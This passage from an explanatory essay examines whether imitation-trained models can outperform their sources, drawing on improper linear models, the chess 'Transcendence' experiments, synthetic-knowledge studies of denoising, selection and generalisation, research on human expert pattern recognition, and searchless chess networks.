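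### What the formulas really learned

Goldberg's explanation was that each formula captured a psychologist's strategy and removed the random errors in applying it. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, pointed out that this explanation needs another test. If the strategy matters, a formula that copies it should do better than one with arbitrary weights. He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, generated 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five data sets. They fixed only the direction of each variable's effect, so that a better test score, for instance, always raised the predicted grade.

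| What people predicted | People | Formulas imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
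| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The numbers are average correlations with the true outcome. On the whole, random weights did about as well as the weights learned from people, and equal weights did better than either. The imitating formulas' advantage therefore came mostly from adding up relevant information consistently, rather than from the particular weights they had learned. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what information to look for but bad at combining it.

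Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, measured the effect of inconsistency more directly. Psychologists had rated 847 candidates for management jobs on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given each candidate an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a randomly weighted sum of the seven and compared how well each predicted the candidates' later job performance. When every candidate got the same random weights, the sum predicted performance better than the psychologists did in 77% of 10,000 simulations in one data set and in all of them in the other two. When each candidate got new random weights, it did better in only 0%, 8% and 22% of simulations in the three data sets. The psychologists' sense of which qualities mattered was usually better than chance, but applying it inconsistently reduced their accuracy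 by more than it had added.

These studies make it plausible that an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. They are a weaker guide to how a language model might do so, because researchers gave each formula a short list of relevant variables and a sensible way to combine them. A language model has to learn from raw text which features matter and how to represent them. Even the form of the variables can matter. In one study of bank loan officers predicting bankruptcies, 77% of the officers did better than the formulas imitating them. After Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios, 72% of the formulas did better than the officers they imitated.

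### Why a vote can beat every voter

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model trained only to imitate can surpass its sources. They call the sources f₁ to fₖ and the trained model f̂, and write R for the average score on a set of test questions. Transcendence means that

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

so the model has to beat the best source overall, though not on every question. Their analysis assumes unlimited training data and a model that can learn any distribution perfectly. It also assumes that every source is equally likely to have answered any given question.

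Under these conditions, a model sampled at temperature 1 can never achieve transcendence. Training makes its probabilities equal to the average of the sources' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

The argument from the average holds in one case, when a model exactly reproduces a mixture of equally represented sources. If three chess players find the best move in 30%, 40% and 50% of positions, such a model finds it in 40%. An average cannot be higher than the largest number in it, so the model cannot outperform the best player.

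Lowering the temperature changes this because it makes common answers even more common. Suppose the model gives the best move in a position a probability of 0.4 and each of three blunders a probability of 0.2. At temperature 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time. Near temperature 0, it plays the best move almost every time. This works like a vote among the model's sources, in which the best move wins if it gets more votes than any single blunder, even without a majority.

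Now suppose that 60% of players make the same blunder and the other 40% find the best move. The vote goes to the blunder, and lowering the temperature makes the model worse:

| Temperature | Chance of the best move if the blunders differ | Chance of the best move if the players share one blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The best move can win the vote even if no player usually finds it. Suppose one player chooses a bad move on the left of the board 50% of the time, the best move 40% of the time and a bad move on the right 10% of the time. A second player also chooses the best move 40% of the time, but the percentages for the two bad moves are swapped. On average, the best move gets 40% and each bad move gets 30%.

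Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperature produces transcendence exactly when the model's most probable answers score higher, on average, than the best source. This can happen when the only source is an expert who knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random. Goldberg's psychologists resemble this expert, except that his formulas discarded some of their valid judgments along with the randomness.

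### Chess models that learned from weak players

Chess is a convenient test because players have numerical ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on human games from the website Lichess, each with 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The first model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, the second from players up to 1300, and the third from players up to 1500. The models saw each game as a string of text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict what came next. They received no rules, no picture of the board and no player ratings. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

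At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. In a more detailed analysis, the weaker of the two was rated about 1450. This is a large gain, since a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% of the points under the usual rating formula. The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures, as the theory predicts. But Zhang and Malach (2024) note in *Transcendence*, a blog post about the study, that the average player is rated around 1500, so the gain took the models from weak play to average play.

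To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games by the model trained on players up to 1000. For every move it made at low temperature, they drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Low temperature raised this chance by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The model's higher rating came mainly from relatively large gains in a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake.

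The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' mistakes were not varied enough. They measured how widely players' choices were spread over the legal moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The spread was widest among players rated up to 1000 and narrowest among players rated up to 1500. They propose that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who also makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 is not simply a noisier version of one rated 2000.

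This is plausible because a vote can remove good moves that most voters overlook along with scattered blunders. Suppose 5% of players see a winning sacrifice and 60% choose the same safe move. At temperature 1, the model plays the sacrifice once in 20 times, but near temperature 0 it almost never does, because it nearly always picks the safe move.

However, the evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from three models, and the measure of variety mostly covers openings and endgames, since most middlegame positions occur only once. All three models also ended up at roughly the same strength, so the experiment can't rule out that a network of this size that isn't given the board position stops improving near 1500, whichever players' games it learns from.

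Maia, a separate family of chess networks, supports the main finding. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built the networks to predict human moves, training one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. In a given position, each network plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, without searching through possible continuations. The lowest-level network learned from players rated between 1100 and 1200, but *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that its rating in fast games on Lichess was 1487. Zhang and Malach say this result was the main inspiration for their study.

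The network correctly predicts just over half of the moves made by players rated about 1100, yet it plays much better than they do. The most common move is the best single guess even when many players will choose something else, and a player who always made it would avoid most individual lapses. Chess networks can become far stronger by learning from a strong program's evaluations or by playing against themselves, but they then have more to learn from than the moves of weak players.

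Zhang and colleagues also tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures improved the answers, which suggests that removing noise helps with language too. The result does not show transcendence, because nobody compared the models with the best writers they had learned from.

The chess results also don't show that a model can invent anything. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not, or that low temperature leads to new abstract reasoning. The players the models imitated could have made all of the same moves, and the models improved by choosing the better ones more reliably.

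### The limits of voting

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the removal of scattered errors denoising. They distinguish it from selection, in which a model follows whoever knows the subject, and generalisation, in which it combines knowledge that no single source held in full. To study all three, they built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and things connected by 54,500 facts. They copied its structure from a real database but invented the names, so no model could have learned the facts in earlier training. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs about this world in sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss."

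For denoising, each expert knew the same share of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, with errors drawn independently. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the experts' paragraphs and asked it to complete the facts. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% correctly at temperature 0. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones, so the right answer was the most common. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

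Real people's errors are less independent, because people read the same textbooks and repeat the same rumours. In a 1965 book that Goldberg quotes, Cronbach and Gleser warned that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a formula that imitates the judges will reproduce those misconceptions.

A standard result in statistics shows how much this matters when people estimate a number. If each person's errors have a variance of 1 and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in the average of n people is

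ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If people's errors are independent, averaging 100 people's answers reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.01. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls only to about 0.31, and adding a million more people would not bring it below 0.3. More training text from the same kinds of sources therefore helps less and less once the independent errors have averaged out. Shared errors can do more harm in a vote between distinct answers, as in the chess example, because a shared wrong answer can get the most votes.

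### Following whoever knows the subject

Learning from specialists can help a model avoid shared errors. Zhang and colleagues considered a case in which each expert knows one subject and guesses at random on every other. With ten such experts and 20 possible answers, the right answer gets a probability of 14.5% and each wrong answer gets 4.5%. The right answer is therefore the most likely one even though only one expert knows it, as long as the other nine don't tend to make the same wrong guess.

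Abreu and colleagues drop the assumption that everyone writes equally often about everything. A lawyer is more likely than a doctor to write about contracts, so the text on contracts already gives the lawyer more weight. For two sources, a and b, they show that transcendence requires

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0

where E is the average over the test questions, r(a) and r(b) are the two sources' scores on a question, and g(a) and g(b) are the probabilities that a text on that question comes from each of them. In words, the source that does better on a question must tend to be the one that writes more about it.

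The proof starts from the model's score on a question, which at temperature 1 is g(a)r(a) + g(b)r(b). For the model to beat a overall, the average of g(b)(r(b) − r(a)) must be positive. For it to beat b, the average of g(a)(r(a) − r(b)) must be positive. Adding these two conditions gives the one above.

Suppose the lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones correctly, and the doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 60%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model answers 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the questions correctly at temperature 1, surpassing both. It would only match them, at 60%, if they wrote equally often on both subjects, and it would score 42% if each wrote 80% of the text on the other's subject.

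Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the model will outperform its best source. If the lawyer also answered 90% of medical questions correctly, the doctor answered 80%, and their writing habits stayed the same, the condition would still hold. But the model would score 80% overall, below the lawyer's 90%, because some of its answers would follow the weaker source.

In the experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the fictional facts into 5,000 topics. Each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain topics. A setting called α controlled how closely the experts kept to what they knew. At α = 1, an expert never wrote about a topic on which all their beliefs were wrong. At α = 0.8, the expert included facts from such topics 20% of the time, but still included every fact from topics they knew perfectly. The model's accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts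 it came close to a perfect score, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

The result is striking, but the conditions were favourable. Even at the lowest setting, experts were five times as likely to write about what they knew best as about what they knew least. In public writing, people often stick less closely to what they know. In the earlier ostrich example, non-specialists wrote most of the texts, so the subject alone did not favour the zoologists. The experiment also seems to have generated the experts' false beliefs by random substitution, so it is weaker evidence about misconceptions that many people share.

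### Combining what no single source knew

Selection works only if at least one source knows the answer. To test generalisation, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that took two facts to answer, such as who heads the government of the place where Glimmerhold died. One expert might know the place of death and another the head of its government, but no expert knew both. The experts made no mistakes in this experiment, so there were no errors for majority voting to remove.

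Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, on paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 two-step examples. In each example, one expert knew both facts, so the model could learn the form of the task without seeing the test answers. Its accuracy on questions that combined different experts' knowledge rose with the number of examples. With all 80,000, it answered 34% of these questions correctly. A shortcut that ignored the first fact and gave the most common answer of the right type would have scored about 20%.

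The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so its failures came from difficulty combining them without writing anything down. Rewording the paragraphs of single facts in several ways raised the score only to 37%, and rewording the two-step examples made no difference. In preliminary tests, larger models did little better.

Writing down the intermediate step helped much more. When Abreu and colleagues trained the model to name the place first and then the head of its government, it answered over 60% of the questions correctly. They point out that this turns a generalisation problem into a selection problem, because the model can take each step from an expert who knows it. A model that reasons in writing can therefore reach answers that none of its sources could have given, if it can break the question into parts that some of them could answer.

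Abreu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a model would learn to combine facts. Memorising every two-step answer takes one stored entry per example. Storing the single facts and a rule for chaining them takes one entry per fact, plus a fixed number of entries for the rule. Once the training data contain more two-step examples than that total, chaining is the simpler solution. A learner that prefers simple solutions will adopt it and can then answer new combinations too.

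In the experiment, the 80,000 examples outnumbered the 54,500 facts, yet the model still failed on about two thirds of the new combinations when it had to answer directly. Either the rule takes a lot of network capacity to encode, or training does not reliably find the simplest solution. The argument explains why a network might learn to chain facts, but we can't use it to predict how often a given network will do so.

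Every answer in these tests followed from facts already in the training text. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", which they leave to future work.

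## Is human expertise itself pattern recognition?

Since the 1940s, many psychologists have argued that experts owe much of their skill to recognising familiar patterns. The phrase "just pattern matching" implies that human expertise works differently from a model's, which these psychologists dispute. Their best-known evidence comes from chess.

### What chess masters see

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess players of different strengths choose a move. Chase and Simon recount in *Perception in Chess* (1973) that he found no large differences in how many moves the players considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters were better at picking the right moves to examine, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet repeats de Groot's remark that the world champion Max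 Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

De Groot also showed players an unfamiliar position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of about 25 pieces on the correct squares.

Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. They showed each player positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, for five seconds. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers scattered the same kinds of pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes later experiments, which found that experts remember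 random positions somewhat better than other players do, but the difference is much smaller than with real positions.

Chase and Simon therefore proposed that masters, like everyone else, can hold only a handful of items in short-term memory, but that their items are bigger. A beginner remembers a king, a rook and three pawns as five things, while a master recognises them as one familiar defensive formation, or chunk, and needs to remember only which formation it was.

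Chase and Simon timed the players as they rebuilt each position and treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between chunks. Pieces placed in quick succession were usually related in the game, for instance because one defended the other. In middle-game positions, the master's first chunk contained 3.8 pieces on average and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were chains of pawns, the standard formation around a castled king, or clusters of pieces of the same colour.

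The master recalled an average of 7.7 chunks per middle-game position and the beginner 5.3, although they should have recalled equally many if everyone's short-term memory has the same capacity. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might group chunks into larger structures, or work out where some pieces ought to be. They could not tell whether either explanation was right because the experiment included only one master.

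The master had mostly stored reusable parts in memory rather than whole games. In a further test with nine positions from a puzzle book, he recognised four, but he recalled those hardly better than the others (83% of the pieces against 79%). Of the four meanings of "pattern matching", this is much closer to recombining familiar fragments than to looking up a stored answer.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give the usual estimate that a chess master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. The lower figure comes from computer simulations of how many patterns a program needs to match a master's recall, and at least one critic has called it too high.

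Recognising a chunk of three or four pieces is rarely enough for a player to choose a move. To explain how recognition leads to a move, Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon proposed that frequently used chunks grow into templates. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* explains that a template has a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. For a familiar opening, the core might include most of the pawns and the castled king, with a slot for the bishop's square. A player who recognises the position can then recall the plans and moves that usually suit it.

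Remembering a position is different from understanding it. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) tested understanding by asking 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, to judge who was winning. The players saw each of 56 positions for five seconds and chose one of seven answers, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. The researchers measured accuracy against a chess program's answers. Stronger players were more accurate, and playing strength explained 44% of the variation in players' errors. Accuracy fell when there were more pieces on the board, as template theory predicts if players build their judgment from smaller patterns.

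### Recognition at a fire

Recognition also seems to guide experts who have no time to compare options. In a 1986 study, Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how fireground commanders, who direct firefighters at the scene, make decisions. The commanders usually thought of only one possible action, according to Kahneman and Klein, though the researchers had expected them to compare two.

In what Klein called a recognition-primed decision, a fire commander recognises the type of fire, which brings a plausible action to mind, and then imagines carrying it out in that particular building. If it seems likely to work, the commander gives the order. If there is a problem, the commander adjusts the plan, and considers another only if the first can't be repaired.

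Researchers in this tradition usually rely on interviews and identify experts by their colleagues' opinions and a record of success rather than by a score. The evidence therefore shows more about how respected commanders decide than about how good their decisions are.

Interviews can reveal knowledge that experts have trouble putting into words. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew, but researchers asked them about specific cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

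In Simon's account of such judgments, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote in 1992. On this view, a nurse notices that an infant is ill in much the same way that anyone notices a friend looks tired.

Kahneman and Klein apply the same idea to creative intuition. They cite a test in which people look for a word that goes with three others, such as "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly think of "sky", but everyone can see that it fits. The answer feels original, although the associations were already in memory. Because the test has a known answer, it can't show that all creative work consists of finding old associations.

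### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman is known for documenting the errors of intuition and Klein for documenting its successes, but they agreed that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

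Firefighting largely meets the first condition because there are usually some warning signs before a building collapses. Picking individual stocks does not, because the price already reflects any public information that would help. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet it either. In a study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argue that more experience would not have helped, because large historical developments are too complex to predict. They also argue that simple formulas beat clinicians in Meehl's studies partly because people have trouble finding weak cues.

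People can also learn the wrong lesson from regular conditions. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which hospital patients would develop typhoid. His hunches kept coming true because he checked them by examining the patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them.

Even for real experts, only part of their work may meet the conditions. Auditors can be skilled at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein consider this normal in professions, and they warn that confidence is a poor guide to where a person's expertise ends. An intuition based on thousands of cases can feel the same as one based on a misleading resemblance.

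Experience alone doesn't make someone an expert. The psychologist Anders Ericsson emphasised deliberate practice, meaning exercises designed to correct particular weaknesses, with feedback on each attempt. Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master needs about 10,000 hours of preparation, but a casual player could spend as long at the board and repeat the same mistakes. This is consistent with the idea that expertise is recognition, but it suggests that seeing many examples may not be enough to acquire the patterns.

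### How much do experts work out?

If chess skill were only recognition, extra thinking time would hardly matter. One way to test this is to compare slow games with fast ones, in which players have little time to search possible continuations.

The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared games that the same top grandmasters had played at different speeds. They used a computer to count blunders, generally defined as moves worse than the best available by the equivalent of at least one and a half pawns. According to Gobet, the grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves with about three minutes per move, and 6.85 with less than 30 seconds. For a player who makes 40 moves a game, that is a change from one blunder every five games to slightly more than one every four.

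Chabris and Hearst took this as evidence that search is important. Gobet drew nearly the opposite conclusion, because the players made only 36.5% more blunders when they lost more than five sixths of their thinking time. He considered that a surprisingly small increase if search were the main source of their skill. He also pointed out that counting blunders misses the small errors that decide many games between grandmasters. The figures show that more time helps, but neither side had made a prediction precise enough for the figures to settle how much skill comes from search.

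Studies that follow a player's thinking about a single position provide better evidence. Chassy and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Moxley and others, in which players had five minutes to think. Stronger players had better first ideas, as the recognition theory predicts. In complex positions, however, players at every level tended to improve on their first idea. The quality of the first move they mentioned explained 7.8% of the variation in playing strength, while that of their final choice explained 15.2%.

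Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (2025), studied two positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times on Lichess. In one, the move that looked best at first glance was also best after a deep computer search. In the other, a deeper search found a different move that raised the estimated chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players in slower games chose better moves only in the second position. Weak players gained the most. Strong players already chose well in the fastest games, though they also improved with more time. This suggests that practice lets people see at a glance some of what they once had to calculate, but two positions are too few to say how often that happens.

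Recognition and search play different roles in choosing a move. In Gobet's theory, a player recognises patterns in the position on the board, imagines a move, recognises patterns in the resulting position and continues from there. Recognition makes the search manageable by suggesting the few moves worth considering. The search can then show that the first suggestion was wrong.

Klein's commanders do something similar when they imagine how a plan would play out before ordering it. They come up with the plan through recognition, but to see that it would fail in a particular building, they need some idea of how fire spreads and what holds up the roof. Many psychologists would call this a causal model, a representation of what affects what that a person can apply to a case they have never seen.

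The need for such understanding is clearest when familiar methods stop working. In 1986, Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who carry out known procedures quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who also understand why the procedures work and can devise new ones. For example, a cook who runs out of butter can look for a substitute if they know what butter does in the sauce, but a cook without that knowledge may not know what to do, even after making the sauce a thousand times.

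Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Years of fighting ordinary fires would not have taught them what to expect. Recognition can still help by alerting an expert that something is wrong, as when a doctor realises that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness. The doctor then has to search deliberately for the diagnosis.

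### Everyday reasoning in people and models

Causal models should make reasoning less dependent on irrelevant details. Someone who understands that turning around doesn't move a city or a painting should answer questions about both equally well. Studdiford and Lupyan tested whether people and language models reason this way, using 433 everyday questions in 11 categories. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%, and people answered correctly 71% of the time.

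Small details affected both groups' answers. The correct compass direction stayed the same when Ali, or somebody north of Ali's reference point, turned around. People answered such questions correctly 64% of the time when they involved distant places such as Chicago and 58% when they involved nearby objects such as a painting. The contrast was much larger in a follow-up test, where 79% of people told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove said the coffee would get colder. When the story had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% said the stew would get colder. Perhaps they assumed that Ali was about to heat it, which would be a sensible reading of an odd story. Even so, the answer depended on what people know about coffee and stew, not only on where the food was.

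The models tended to do worse on the kinds of question that people found difficult. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model from Google, matched people most closely. Across the 22 combinations of category and question format, the correlation between people's accuracy and how strongly the model favoured the right answer was 0.89, although the model averaged only 61%. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which outscored people, resembled them less because they avoided many common human mistakes.

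Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the resemblance in the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each question, they made some changes that should not affect the answer, such as replacing a painting with a mountain, and others that should, such as replacing "North" with "South". They copied a head's activity from an altered question into the model's processing of the original and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers shifted. This let them rank heads by whether they responded more to the content or to the abstract relation.

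Next, the researchers switched off each kind of head. Removing the content-sensitive heads quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's. Removing the abstraction-sensitive heads did less damage than removing heads at random. The results were similar when they combined 15 models. The researchers conclude that the models answer like people because they match patterns, although the models also represent abstract relations.

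The experiment is good evidence that content-sensitive processing contributes to these models' humanlike answers, but it is not conclusive. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also hurt accuracy more than switching off the others, and these heads tend to sit in earlier layers of the network, so removing them may disrupt much of the processing that follows. The researchers could not run this experiment on people, whose similar mistakes might have a different cause.

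The study also provides little evidence about experts, because its participants were online workers answering brief questions for which they had no special training. Studdiford and Lupyan note that people often need diagrams or written procedures to reason well about formal problems, and that someone who makes a mistake about the painting can reconsider and notice it. A structural engineer who checks a first impression with a calculation is using these same resources. The results make it harder to claim that ordinary human reasoning is free of pattern matching, but they don't show that pattern matching is all an expert does.

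### Are brains predictors too?

In his 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares people and models in a different way. He argues that the phrase "just a next-token predictor" confuses how a system learned with what it does once it has learned. He sees a close parallel between people and models at each of four levels:

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the learner | Evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction | Companies seeking profit |
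| How it learns | Largely by predicting what the senses will report next | Largely by predicting the next token |
| What it learns | Knowledge of the world and methods such as carrying the one in addition | Similar knowledge and methods |
| How it represents them | Patterns of nerve-cell activity that nobody can observe by introspection | Patterns of numbers that a chatbot could not describe if asked |

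The second row relies on predictive processing, also called predictive coding. According to this theory, the brain maintains a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict incoming sensory signals. When the actual signals differ, the brain updates the model. Someone who has learned that tigers pounce will better predict what they will see and feel when they meet one. Alexander suggests that children learn addition partly this way, because knowing how to add lets them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

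The parallel is looser than it looks in the table. Predictive processing is an influential theory, but scientists disagree about how much of the brain it explains, and Alexander relies on a short encyclopedia definition. He calls its resemblance to next-token prediction very close but not exact. One difference is that a child can drop a cup and see what happens, while a base model learns only from text others chose to write. People also learn from pain and reward, which make some predictions matter far more than others.

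Alexander's main point still holds despite these differences because it doesn't depend on the brain being a predictor. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about having children. Similarly, training a model to predict tokens doesn't mean that it works internally by looking up which word usually comes next. He cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will end. The model represents the number of characters along a curve in six dimensions and compares it with the line's length by a kind of rotation.

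This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the training method alone that a model can't reason, but it doesn't show that the methods models learn are as good as an expert's. Alexander accepts that some differences between human and AI algorithms might be important, and attributes them to what each has learned to predict.

### Can pattern matchers therefore be experts?

Experts match patterns, but this doesn't show that a system that matches patterns can be an expert, because pattern matching may be necessary for expertise without being sufficient. *Pattern machines that we don't understand*, a blog post that discusses both Klein's experts and language models, warns that the two differ so much in structure and in how they learn that comparing them may teach us little about the models.

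Research on human experts weakens the argument that a machine can't reach expert level by recognising patterns. If a master finds a strong move largely by recognising the position, relying on recognition isn't in itself a reason to expect weak moves from a machine. Whether a particular machine can match the master depends on what it has had the chance to learn.

Language models may need far more examples than people do to learn a pattern. A master who acquires 50,000 patterns in 10,000 hours learns an average of five an hour, and Kahneman and Klein note that a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of them. Language models train on far more text than any person encounters. The difference may not matter in a subject with plenty of written examples, but it could matter a great deal for a disease that doctors have described only a few times.

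The feedback is different too. Next-token prediction gives a model the immediate, unambiguous feedback that helps intuition develop, but that feedback concerns what the writer wrote rather than what happened. If a nurse's notes describe an infant's symptoms and later record the blood test, predicting the notes requires predicting the infection, so the model gets feedback on both. If the notes came from the physician who spread typhoid, a model would learn that his hunches were reliable, and neither the notes nor his own experience would reveal that he was spreading the disease.

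Some useful patterns may also be missing from the text. The neonatal nurses relied on signs that textbooks didn't contain and that they couldn't describe until researchers questioned them. A model trained on every textbook would not have learned those signs, unless it could piece them together from patient records. A model trained on measurements or images of the infants might find them, and perhaps others that the nurses had missed.

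Recognizing patterns is useful only if it leads to good decisions. Someone who learned to rebuild thousands of chess positions from memory without learning which moves to play in them would do well in Chase and Simon's experiment but lose most games. Human players can't turn off their ability to look ahead, so it is difficult to measure how well they would play by recognition alone. With a chess program, however, a developer can remove the search and have the network choose moves without looking ahead.

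## What do search and reinforcement learning add to prediction?

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a chess network can play without search. Their largest network, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) with 270 million parameters, reached grandmaster level in fast games against people. It had learned from judgments that the chess engine Stockfish reached by searching, rather than from people's moves.

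### Chess at a glance

The researchers took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one at a time. The network received a position and a possible move, and learned to predict which of 128 ranges Stockfish's estimate fell into. To choose a move, the program ran the network on every legal move and played the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without working out any replies.

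The network earned a Lichess rating of 2895 over 174 games against people. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring a complete series of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the network can't have looked up most of the answers.

Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Part of the gap may come from the ratings themselves, since people on Lichess mostly play other people and programs mostly play other programs. People also resign when they are clearly losing, while programs play on, and this network had trouble finishing won games. Its input was only the current position, so when several moves looked winning, it could switch from one plan to another. Strong players who reviewed its games found that most of its losses to programs each came from a single tactical blunder, the kind of mistake that search catches.

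The researchers partly fixed the problem with won games by using Stockfish. When the network gave each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them. The rating of 2895 therefore includes a little search, but only in positions the network had almost won.

Unfamiliar starting positions were harder for the network. When Ruoss and colleagues had a smaller version play Fischer random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, its rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

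They also compared predicting values with copying moves. Suppose Stockfish gives three moves winning chances of 62%, 61% and 5%. Training a network to copy Stockfish's choice treats the second and third moves as equally wrong, while training it to predict the values teaches it that the second move is nearly as good as the first. Trained on the same million games, the network that predicted values solved 83% of the puzzles and the one that copied moves solved 66%.

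Some of this advantage came from more data, because each position provides about 30 values but only one best move. When both networks trained on 40 million examples, the value network was still about 250 rating points stronger, enough to score roughly 81% against the copying network. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining gap would close if the copying network learned how strongly Stockfish preferred each move, instead of only its first choice.

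The experiment shows that a network can play expert chess largely by recognition. The network does not explicitly compare lines of play, though it may do some step-by-step calculation internally, since versions with more layers played better up to about 16 layers. But it learned from evaluations that Stockfish produced by search. It also remained weaker than Stockfish, which was rated 2713 against programs, and Ruoss and colleagues consider this kind of training unlikely to produce a player much better than Stockfish. Most human writing is less informative training data than Stockfish's evaluations, because it records what the writer chose and seldom evaluates every alternative.

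### How AlphaGo learned to play Go

The board game Go was harder for computers than chess. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and games are longer. Tian and Zhu (2015) described predicting the next move with a neural network as "a pure pattern-matching approach". They noted that it could play as well as open-source search programs that had limited time to search. DeepMind's AlphaGo started with the same kind of prediction.

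To build AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a network on 30 million positions from games on a Go website. The network learned to assign a probability to every legal move, much as a language model does for every token. The move it rated most probable matched the human move in 57% of new positions.

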